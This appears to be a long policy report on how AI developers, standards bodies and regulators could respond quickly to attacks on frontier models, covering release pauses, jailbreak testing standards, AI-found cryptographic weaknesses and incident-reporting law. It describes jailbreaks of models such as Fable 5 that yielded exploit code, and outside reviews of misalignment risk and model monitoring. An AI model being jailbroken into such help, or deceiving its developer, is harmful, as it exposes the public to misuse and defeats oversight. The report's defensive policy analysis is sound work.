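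The fourth case is Anthropic's general claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims that their developer did not intend). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October, at least 81 days later. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

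An outside review that takes three months is far too slow for responding to an attack but reasonable for a judgement of this kind. However, the company may go on relying on the claim after the reason for it has lapsed. If the models are safe because their capabilities are limited, each more capable model needs a new argument, however recent the last report. Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a risk report, which would help. But it publishes a report only every three to six months, so a new model can arrive between reports. Its policy calls for a separate analysis when a new model is significantly more capable or risky, and METR's findings make those analyses more important than the regular reports.

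### Using release dates to buy time

A board that can't decide fast enough can delay a model's release. Until the model is released, outsiders can't jailbreak it or use it to find flaws in other people's software. The developer can use that time to improve its safeguards or let defenders use the model first.

Anthropic tried early access for defenders in April 2026 with Project Glasswing. Its model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the company decided not to release it to the public. Instead it gave access to a group of companies that included Apple, Google and Microsoft, to the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. It also promised them up to $100 million in usage credits.

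OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls such a period a "defender's window" and warns that the advantage may be temporary. The window's length depends on when attackers get an equally capable model from someone else. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6-7 months. If that gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model of similar ability would be due in October or November 2026.

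Six or seven months is barely enough for much of the work. If a vendor takes the full 90 days that Project Zero currently allows to fix a flaw, and a typical organisation takes another 43 days to install the fix (the median in Verizon's figures), defenders have about 50 to 80 days left to find the flaw. Even then, half the organisations would still be unprotected when the open-weight model arrived. If vendors had a 30-day deadline instead, defenders would have 110 to 140 days to search.

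The window could also close sooner if a rival company released a closed model of similar ability that attackers could jailbreak, or if an attacker stole a model before its release. The six to seven months is therefore closer to a best case than a guarantee. The window applies to each model separately, so a developer that releases a stronger model every few months has to repeat the exercise each time.

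In November 2026 Anthropic went further. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced three measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026):

- The company has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- It has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment.
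- As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

The pause on releases has the most direct effect on attacks, because it keeps new abilities away from people who would misuse them. It also has an end condition, although it would be more convincing if Amodei specified how good the filters have to be. FAR.AI's tests suggest one possible standard, a minimum cost of finding a universal jailbreak.

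The delay in training does much less to slow AI overall. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. A small effect is plausible, since Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and other developers haven't promised to wait. But Anthropic still gets six more weeks to secure its own systems, which is valuable even if the others don't slow down.

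Fourteen days would be enough to notice some problems but not others. OpenAI's staff recognised the faults in GPT-4o within two or three days of its release, while Anthropic took about two months to find the false police tip. The wait will be more useful if staff search the model's logs instead of only watching for complaints.

### Commercial pressure, self-judgement and unequal access

Critics doubt that a company will restrict its own products when money is at stake. The people who make these decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic also answer for the company's revenue, and both companies' rules take competitors into account. Anthropic no longer promises to keep its risks acceptably low regardless of what rivals do, because it fears that a responsible developer that paused alone would leave AI development to less careful ones. OpenAI can lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally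 dangerous model without them, but it must say so publicly and stay more protective than the competitor.

Staffing is another possible weak point. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Outsiders can't easily tell which account is right, which is a reason for a company to publish who is on call and who sits on its review board.

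There is some evidence that companies will give up time and computing power for safety. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any such run. But company leaders who impose a pause can also end it when a competitor catches up.

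This pressure remains under an on-call system that restricts by default, but an executive can no longer keep a dangerous feature running just by putting off the decision. Because the restriction takes effect automatically, the executive has to overrule it in writing, with reasons the directors can read, and few people will want to sign such an order on weak grounds.

Self-judgement is a different problem, because even honest staff can overrate their own work. METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, partly because of examples that the company had left out of the public version of its report. Anthropic says it wants outside review to become normal, and the trust has to approve the reviewers. For now, its policy requires a full outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers models that can largely automate AI research and its public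 version omits important information.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. It sets out rules for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Embedded assessment should reveal more than a public report can, and the outside auditors that several developers have promised the White House they will hire may add another check. But OpenAI still chooses its assessors, and assessors who depend on continued access have a reason to soften their criticism. Neither group can act within an hour, so they are better suited to reviewing the on-call person's decisions afterwards than to making urgent decisions themselves.

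Early access raises a question of fairness. Most of the best-known participants in Project Glasswing are large American companies. For months, they had access to a tool that their smaller competitors and most foreign governments couldn't use. They could also learn about flaws in software that others depend on.

Much of the benefit spreads beyond the first participants, since a fix to a widely used browser or to Linux protects everyone who installs it. But an organisation with its own unusual software doesn't benefit from those fixes, and the most important software doesn't always belong to a large company, as PHP2Shell showed. Giving everyone access at once would be fairer, but attackers would get the model on the same day. A developer can reduce the unfairness by choosing participants according to how many people their software protects, publishing the criteria, and reserving places and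 paid help for small projects. It can also widen access in stages as the first participants finish their fixes, so that the defenders' head start doesn't become a lasting privilege for the developer's biggest customers.

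## How can standards bodies keep their rules current?

A standards body can keep its rules current by writing a lasting standard that states the result a developer has to achieve, and listing the attacks to test in a separate document, since those change every few months. Formal standards often take about three years to write, so one that named particular attacks would probably be out of date by the time it was published. In 2026 cryptographers twice responded to an AI discovery within days, but they had advantages that people working on AI safeguards mostly lack.

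### How a formal standard is made

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish standards that companies use worldwide, and run a joint committee on AI. Their members are national standards bodies, which appoint experts to do the writing. The experts' employers usually pay for their time. A typical standard goes through six stages:

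1. Members vote on whether to start the project, normally over 12 weeks.
2. A working group writes a draft.
3. The committee comments on the draft and looks for a consensus.
4. All national members vote on it over 12 weeks. It needs the support of two-thirds of the committee's voting members, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against.
5. If the text then changes in substance, members vote again over eight weeks.
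6. ISO and IEC publish the standard.

Committees choose a schedule of 18, 24 or 36 months to develop a standard. Even if a working group wrote a draft overnight that needed no changes and could skip the last vote, the other two votes would take 24 weeks. Members then review the standard at least every five years. They can start a revision sooner, but if they don't, it could take up to eight years to cover a class of attack discovered just after publication, with five years until the review and up to three for the revision.

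Standards bodies vote slowly because a standard may end up in contracts and laws in dozens of countries, and a country that had no chance to object has little reason to adopt it.

### The European AI standards

CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, follow similar steps. If the European Commission requests a standard from them to support a law and accepts the result, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The EU's AI Act relies on these standards for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants.

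| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards on ten subjects, including risk management and cybersecurity, by 30 April 2025 |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force, with most high-risk duties due to start on 2 August 2026 |
| April 2025 | The deadline passes without a finished set of standards |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures to finish the most delayed drafts by the end of 2026 |
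| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk duties |
| 2026 | EU legislators move the start to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices |

The original schedule allowed 23 months, much less than ISO's longest track, and the experts had to start before legislators had settled the text of the Act. One of the emergency measures lets a draft that passes the public enquiry be published without a separate formal vote. That saves some months but removes national members' last chance to object.

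The late standards then delayed the law. Companies argued that they couldn't prepare for duties that nobody had spelled out, and most high-risk duties now start 16 months later than planned. Delaying duties when standards are late also gives companies that dislike those duties a reason to prefer a slow committee. The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards are late, but the legislators moved the dates instead.

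### Faster catalogues with less authority

Several organisations publish guidance on attacks much faster because they don't need the agreement of national members.

| Publication | Some dates | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* | Public draft in March 2023, final editions in January 2024 and March 2025 | Nobody |
| NIST's control overlays for AI | Project under way by September 2025 | Nobody yet, though federal agencies already use the controls it adapts |
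| MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' methods against AI systems | Launched in 2021, with 14 additions on AI agents in October 2025 | Nobody |
| Top 10 risks for language model applications, from OWASP, a non-profit for software security | August 2023 and November 2024, with a separate list for AI agents in December 2025 | Nobody |

NIST is useful partly because it publishes early drafts. Companies could use the classification in its taxonomy ten months before the first final edition and tell the agency where it was wrong. ATLAS is even easier to update because its editors can add one method without revising the rest.

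NIST published the two final editions of its taxonomy 14 months apart, and OWASP published its first two lists 15 months apart. That is quick for a committee but slow compared with OpenAI's GPT-Red, which found a new class of attack during a single training run. The catalogues are therefore better for naming and sorting attacks than for warning about them.

The overlays may gain authority sooner than the others. NIST said when it presented the project that they adapt the controls in SP 800-53, its main catalogue of security measures, to concerns such as a model's integrity and resistance to attack. Federal agencies already have to choose their security measures from that catalogue, so they could add an overlay to their existing requirements without waiting for a new law.

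### HAWK

Cryptographers have a quicker way to test a standard: they invite public attacks on it before it is used. NIST runs public contests in which designers submit algorithms and other cryptographers spend years trying to break them. One candidate, HAWK, was a digital signature scheme meant to resist future quantum computers. Digital signatures let a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) listed HAWK in May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation.

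On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The model Claude Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, found and checked the attack in about 60 hours for about $100,000. For HAWK-256, a small version meant for practice, the expected number of steps in an attack fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

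The designers withdrew HAWK the next day. The full-size versions were still far too strong for anyone to break, but restoring the intended security would have required larger keys, and HAWK's main attraction was its small size. According to a newsletter from Qtonic Quantum (2026), which sells services in this field, the withdrawal came about 17 hours after the public announcement. An outside cryptographer had confirmed the result within about five hours.

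Most of the work fell outside those 17 hours. Anthropic had shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June, which gave them at least four weeks to check it and consider a repair. According to Qtonic Quantum, a separate group had drafted a weaker attack by 17 July with the help of GPT-5.6. If the designers had asked for several more months of secrecy, someone else might well have published first.

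An earlier claim about HAWK shows why the checking was necessary. On 25 June four researchers argued that a far faster attack could break HAWK if certain unproved assumptions held. The cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen spent about 48 hours and perhaps a few hundred prompts building and testing the method with AI models. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) reports that it worked in 17 of 2,467 trials at a tiny size and in none of 51 at double that size. Saarinen traced the problem to one of the assumptions and published his rebuttal on 5 July, ten days after the claim. If NIST had dropped HAWK in June, it would have made the right decision for the wrong reason, and other designers would have worried about an attack that doesn't work.

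### The lattice results of November 2026

The next case involved algorithms that people already use. NIST's main standards for resisting quantum computers, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on lattice problems, a type of mathematical puzzle. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems much faster than expected as they grow larger. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of academic and industry cryptographers, published its verdict the same day.

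CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the attack does not threaten the standards as people use them. Against the smallest versions, it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, which is already an impractically large number. The panel expected others to improve the attack soon, but still advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older methods with far less effort. A day later, the security firm Trail of Bits published *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026). On 3 December, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

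Here too the experts started early, because Anthropic had sent the results to several of CIRG's members on 16 November. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported on 29 November that the new panel had 21 members and that its website did not explain how it chose cases or whether it had any formal authority. An Anthropic employee had announced the panel, though he called it independent. Rumours that AI had broken common encryption were already spreading that weekend, and a group of well-known cryptographers could calm them more credibly than Anthropic, which had made the discovery.

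The same community had faced a false alarm in August, when a researcher claimed to have an efficient quantum algorithm for a problem related to the security of these standards. About two weeks later, three other researchers proved that his approach could not work, according to the security company Keyfactor. An agency that had told everyone to abandon the standards on the first day would have sent them back to weaker methods for no reason.

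### What AI safeguards lack

Cryptographers could answer quickly partly because their results are easy to check. The HAWK attack runs from start to finish on a computer, so anyone can see whether it recovers a key. A computer can also check the proofs behind the lattice results, according to The Record. Results that can't be checked this way can take far longer to verify than to find. Anthropic's model took one week to find a better attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident it was right.

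A jailbreak is moderately hard to check. A tester can rerun it, but it may work only some of the time, and someone has to judge whether the answer is dangerous. A claim that a safeguard resists attack is harder to check, because nobody can prove it mathematically and a failed search for attacks may only mean that the tester didn't look long enough.

Cryptographers also attack published designs. HAWK's specification had been public for years, so anyone could study it without permission. AI developers keep the details of their filters secret, and outsiders can test them only through the product, under terms of service that may forbid it. Some of this secrecy is justified, but it means far fewer people can check a safeguard.

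That group also has less agreement about what counts as success. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report published by GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models. One attempt to fill this gap is UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which offers a step-by-step plan for evaluations. Cryptographers, by contrast, had decades of shared practice before the first AI attack.

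AI safeguards have a clear advantage over cryptographic algorithms because a developer can often replace a filter overnight. Replacing an algorithm in daily use takes years, although HAWK's designers could withdraw it in a day because nobody had deployed it. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan to move away from methods that quantum computers could break. The plan has federal milestones in 2030 and 2031, and NIST will disallow the old methods only after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

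NIST and CIRG both want operators to be able to swap one algorithm for another without interrupting service, a property called crypto agility. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, points out that some military and intelligence equipment may have to run for decades, so its owners will probably need to change algorithms more than once. An AI standard could set a similar requirement for safeguards, for example that developers show they can replace a filter within a day without taking the model offline. Developers of open-weight models could not meet this requirement for copies that people had already downloaded.

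### A standard in two parts

The part of an AI standard that goes through the full procedure could be short. It might require, for example, that no known or easily discovered attack can reliably get the model to help with a biological weapon, and that the developer retests whenever the model or its filters change. Both requirements would still make sense after attackers had changed their methods several times.

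The technical list would name the attack classes to test, the number of attempts and the passing score. A small editorial group could update it every three months under rules the full committee had approved. The next edition would then come out, on average, about six weeks after a new attack class appears, instead of years.

Standards bodies can keep the same categories of attack and change which attacks they test in each release. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) allows this by sorting attacks into a hierarchy according to how they work, with fixed rules for where each belongs. Version 1.0 covers at least one type of attack from each of its eight categories. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, takes its attacks from published work, so the benchmark can't cover a class of attack that nobody has described.

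Legislators need to decide whether a law refers to a particular edition of the list or to whichever edition is current. A law tied to one edition will soon require outdated tests, but following the current edition means the editors can change companies' legal duties without a vote. A reasonable compromise is to let new entries take effect automatically after 60 days unless the regulator objects, so that a public authority remains responsible for them.

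Some findings need to be published in less than three months, so the editors also need to be able to publish interim text. It should have an expiry date, because busy committees rarely go back to remove old entries. ISO already publishes a lighter kind of document that lasts three years and can be renewed once for up to three more. After that, it must be turned into something more permanent or withdrawn. For an attack on AI models, six months would be a better limit. The editors would then have to confirm the entry with proper evidence or let it lapse.

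A standing panel would judge the urgent findings. Like CIRG, it could have well-known members from many institutions, but it should publish in advance how it chooses cases, who pays for its work and when a member must step aside. It would also need strict rules about what it accepts. If its 21 members each gave one day a week, a claim as hard to check as the AES attack, which took two people nearly a month, would use up almost two weeks of the whole panel's time. A working demonstration might take one member an afternoon. The panel could promise a verdict within three days on any attack that its finder can demonstrate on a fixed set of requests, and put the rest in an ordinary queue.

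Staff shortages can keep a standards body from updating its rules on time, even if its process is well designed. A NIST official told CyberScoop that the agency would have made more progress on a queue of cryptography work if it had not recently lost staff.

### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

In July 2026, FAR.AI published an early attempt at such a standard, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0 (Timm et al.), alongside its leaderboard estimating the cost of breaking leading models. The standard requires developers to use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak built from its list of 67 techniques can reliably get usable help with weapons of mass casualty or cyberattacks.

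The standard has the right basic structure, with a requirement about outcomes and a list of techniques that can grow. Its low ambition is sensible too. Timm and colleagues claim only that a model that fails lacks defences other companies already use, not that a model that passes is secure. That claim is much easier to defend to a developer than a judgement about how safe is safe enough. It also lets the standard rise as more companies adopt better defences.

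But words such as "reasonable" and "reliably" leave room for dispute. A developer could argue, for example, that the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak should be higher. Like the leaderboard tests, the standard also leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. FAR.AI promises periodic revisions but hasn't set dates for them.

The tests covered only models that their developers host. FAR.AI's researchers used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to help write the dangerous requests, which suggests that it would be hard for open-weight models to meet the standard.

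The document's biggest weakness is its lack of authority. One non-profit wrote it, no national bodies voted on it, and a company that fails the test risks only bad publicity. This lack of formal backing also explains why the document came out so soon. A regulator or large customer could adopt it by reference, but would then have to decide whether to trust one organisation to write the test, run it and publish the ranking.

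### The costs of frequent updates

Frequent updates favour organisations with more staff. A two-hour call every two weeks, plus two hours of reading for each, takes about 100 hours a year. A large developer can assign several people to that, while a consumer group or a small company may have nobody available. The list could then slowly fill with attacks that the largest developers already block and their smaller competitors don't. The EU helps pay for groups representing consumers, workers and small businesses to take part in standards work, and a list that changes often would need more of this support. Accepting written comments and publishing the reasons for each change would also help people who can't attend.

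Companies also need time to comply. If a full round of tests takes six weeks and the list changes every month, a company can never finish testing against the current edition. Quarterly updates leave it about seven weeks to fix what it finds before the next round. A company should be able to finish an assessment against the edition in force when the assessment began, unless the panel has declared an emergency. Otherwise its engineers may spend more time on paperwork for old attacks than on looking for new ones.

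Published tests become outdated because developers can train on them. FAR.AI's researchers adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording of widely circulated ones. If a model resists 60 of 100 published attacks and its developer then blocks the other 40 one by one, its score rises to 100%, but it may resist new attacks of the same kinds no better than before.

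Keeping the test secret avoids this, and MLCommons does not disclose which attacks it uses. But a developer that fails a secret test can't easily challenge the result or learn what to fix, and outsiders have to trust the people who chose the attacks. FAR.AI, by contrast, gave developers its full results before publication, published a redacted version, and lets governments and established researchers apply for the rest. A standards body could go a little further by publishing the attack classes from the start, keeping the individual attacks secret while they are in use, and releasing retired attacks to developers and approved researchers with each new edition.

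## How can regulators respond within days?

A regulator can respond to an attack within days if the law already lets it order a temporary measure and someone qualified is on duty when the report arrives. Few regulators met both conditions in December 2026. The US government cut off two AI models in June, three days after their release, but it used a power designed to control exports and probably restricted far more than it needed to. The European Union has powers better suited to AI models but few staff to use them.

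How fast a regulator can act depends on whether it can require companies to report incidents, issue orders to individual companies, and make rules for a whole industry. These powers take very different amounts of time to use.

### Reporting deadlines

Several laws now set deadlines for companies to report incidents. *Article 73* of the European Union's AI Act sets the deadlines for high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models can instead sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute (2025) and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describe the code's deadlines.

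| Law or code | What companies report | First report | Later reports | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents with high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | A complete report, if the first was incomplete | Little practical effect until December 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents with the most advanced general-purpose models | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Every 4 weeks, then within 60 days of resolution | Applies to signatories |
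| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents, in digital products | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | 14 days after a fix exists for a flaw; about a month for an incident | In force since 11 September 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents with frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | None required | In force since 1 January 2026 |
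| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents with large developers' frontier models | 72 hours | None required | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

Article 73's official start date was 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and EU legislators have postponed the main rules for those. According to METR, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies only to developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, or have started to, with stricter duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

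Most of these deadlines start only after somebody has been harmed. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as tampering with or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A jailbreak that gets a model to answer every dangerous question therefore needn't be reported until someone uses it to cause harm. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a report earlier, as soon as a company learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw. But it mainly covers devices and software that people install, so a model offered only as an online service will often fall outside it.

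Regulators also need to hear about serious jailbreaks if they want to act before anyone is hurt. They shouldn't require a separate report on each one, since Dreadnode's tool produced 401 full jailbreaks of one model in about three hours. A sensible rule might require developers to report a universal jailbreak for weapons or cyberattacks within 24 hours of confirming it, and to submit a monthly count of the rest.

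No deadline helps until the company notices the incident, which took Anthropic about two months in the case of the false police tip.

Overlapping reporting deadlines also burden developers. After a single theft of model weights, a developer might have to notify offices in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany on different days and under different definitions, while the few engineers needed for those reports are still trying to contain the damage. Article 73 of the EU AI Act reduces this burden by letting companies send an incomplete first report. Regulators could reduce it further by accepting each other's forms.

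Article 73 also forbids a company from altering the system during its investigation in a way that could affect a later search for causes, unless it tells the authorities first. This resembles the advice to save a computer's memory before patching it. A company whose AI model is under attack should be able to comply by saving a copy of the model, its filters and its logs, sending the authorities a two-line notice, and then installing the new filter.

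### Someone to receive the report

Article 73 also requires the authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. If the company uses all of its 15 days, the authority may act as late as 22 days after the company learned of the incident. For a disruption of critical infrastructure, the total is nine days.

California has no such deadline. Its Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, but SB 53 doesn't let that office order a developer to change or withdraw a model. The state's attorney general can seek penalties from a company that breaks the law, but that takes far longer than an attack. The state may therefore do nothing about an incident even if the company reports it on time.

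In the EU, amendments passed in July 2026 centralized more AI supervision. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office, part of the European Commission, is now the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and it will receive serious incident reports. A company with an urgent problem in its chatbot no longer has to work out which of 27 national authorities should lead.

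But the office may not have enough people to act on what it receives. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and says even fewer outside evaluators are qualified to test them. It cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for this supervision by 2030. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) adds that responsibility for AI agents is still divided between national authorities and the AI Office, which could delay intervention. It also says governments struggle to pay for the necessary expertise.

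A week has 168 hours, so keeping one desk staffed around the clock takes more than four people on 38-hour weeks, and five or six once holidays and illness are included. A regulator that wants both a technical expert and a lawyer at their desks at all times needs ten to twelve people. Having staff on call from home costs much less and is probably enough for a regulator that expects a few emergencies a year. Anthropic is setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports at all hours. If nobody at the regulator monitors incoming warnings over the weekend, one sent on Friday evening waits until Monday.

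### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest case of a government restricting a released model began with a jailbreak in June 2026. Most of the dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | The president signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary cooperation between AI developers and the government |
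| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, and Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce lets certain trusted organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 becomes available again worldwide |

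Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the company raised it with senior officials, outside any reporting law. An independent researcher with the same finding would probably have had no one to report it to.

The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 in a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and took effect at once. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Americans lost access too, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality.

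The danger was probably smaller than officials feared. With the jailbreak, Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it was specific enough for others to check. The government lifted the controls after reviewing the evidence with the company.

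The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened before the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official told Axios the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release but failed to persuade it. David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused the company of refusing to fix the jailbreak, according to the Miami Herald. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. Commerce didn't publish its letter at the time, so outsiders had little information.

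The eventual fix was a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases. CyberScoop notes that the filter will probably make Fable 5 harder to use for defending computers, since it also blocks more harmless requests. Export law let Commerce forbid access but gave it no direct way to require a better filter. If Sacks is right that Anthropic was unwilling to act, a power to demand that filter within, say, three days would have dealt with the problem without a shutdown.

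Using export law also created legal trouble. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had concluded that using software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. Before the end of June, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. A regulator can act in an afternoon by stretching an old law, but a court may later find that it lacked the authority.

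The order also hurt defenders. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, objected that it kept the models from allied governments just when they were supposed to use them for cyber defence (The Irish Times, *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026). R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who called the order an "own goal". Anthropic's partners lost access to Mythos 5 for at least 14 days. If attackers get a comparable open-weight model six to seven months after defenders do, the order used up about 7% of the defenders' head start.

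Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce. Anthropic has promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to join the software vulnerability clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 created. Both commitments are voluntary, like the rest of the order's approach to developers.

### The EU AI Office's powers

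The AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and they allow smaller steps than Commerce took. As Christoph describes them, the office can:

1. demand documents and information from a developer;
2. test a model, or appoint independent experts to test it, with access to its source code if necessary;
3. require the developer to comply with the law, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

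The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company the size of Alphabet, 3% would exceed €9 billion.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical discussions with developers as the "first tool of choice". Discussion makes sense for judging whether a company's risk assessment is thorough enough, but it is a poor way to deal with an attack that is already spreading.

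The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out a faster power for emergencies. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the AI Act, meaning that the early evidence suggests a breach.

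A new jailbreak alone may not meet even this low standard, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so finding one doesn't show that a company broke the law. The Commission would have a much better case against a company that ignored a jailbreak already circulating on social media, and a tester could collect the evidence for that in an afternoon.

The regulation gives companies more protection against fines than against emergency orders. Before fining a developer, the Commission must let it see the file and give it at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages. The article on interim measures sets no expiry date, review date or time for the company to respond. A company can still go to the EU's courts, but it would often not need to if the order were short and had a fixed end date.

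Expert help may be hard to find quickly. The Commission can keep a list of independent experts or appoint members of its scientific panel directly, which saves a new selection each time. It has to consider whether an expert has had a contract with the developer, or any other developer, in the past 12 months. That is a reasonable precaution, but many of the people who know how to test these models do it for the companies that make them. The Commission should agree on terms and technical access with several teams in advance, so that it can choose one without a conflict of interest in the case.

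The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act suggests that it will open cases quickly but finish them slowly. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation of X under that law in January 2026, after manipulated sexual images made with X's Grok tool appeared on the platform. Christoph points out that the Commission's first cases under the law began within months of its duties taking effect but produced no fines in their first year.

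### American bills and the White House accord

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to replace improvised orders with a permanent regulator, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, explains that each would place the regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Stronger state laws would stay in force.

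| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies, and developers are liable for some unintended actions by their models |

Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, lets the regulator do the slow part of its work before the public is exposed. But attackers will find new jailbreaks after approval, so the regulator still needs a quick way to restrict an approved model.

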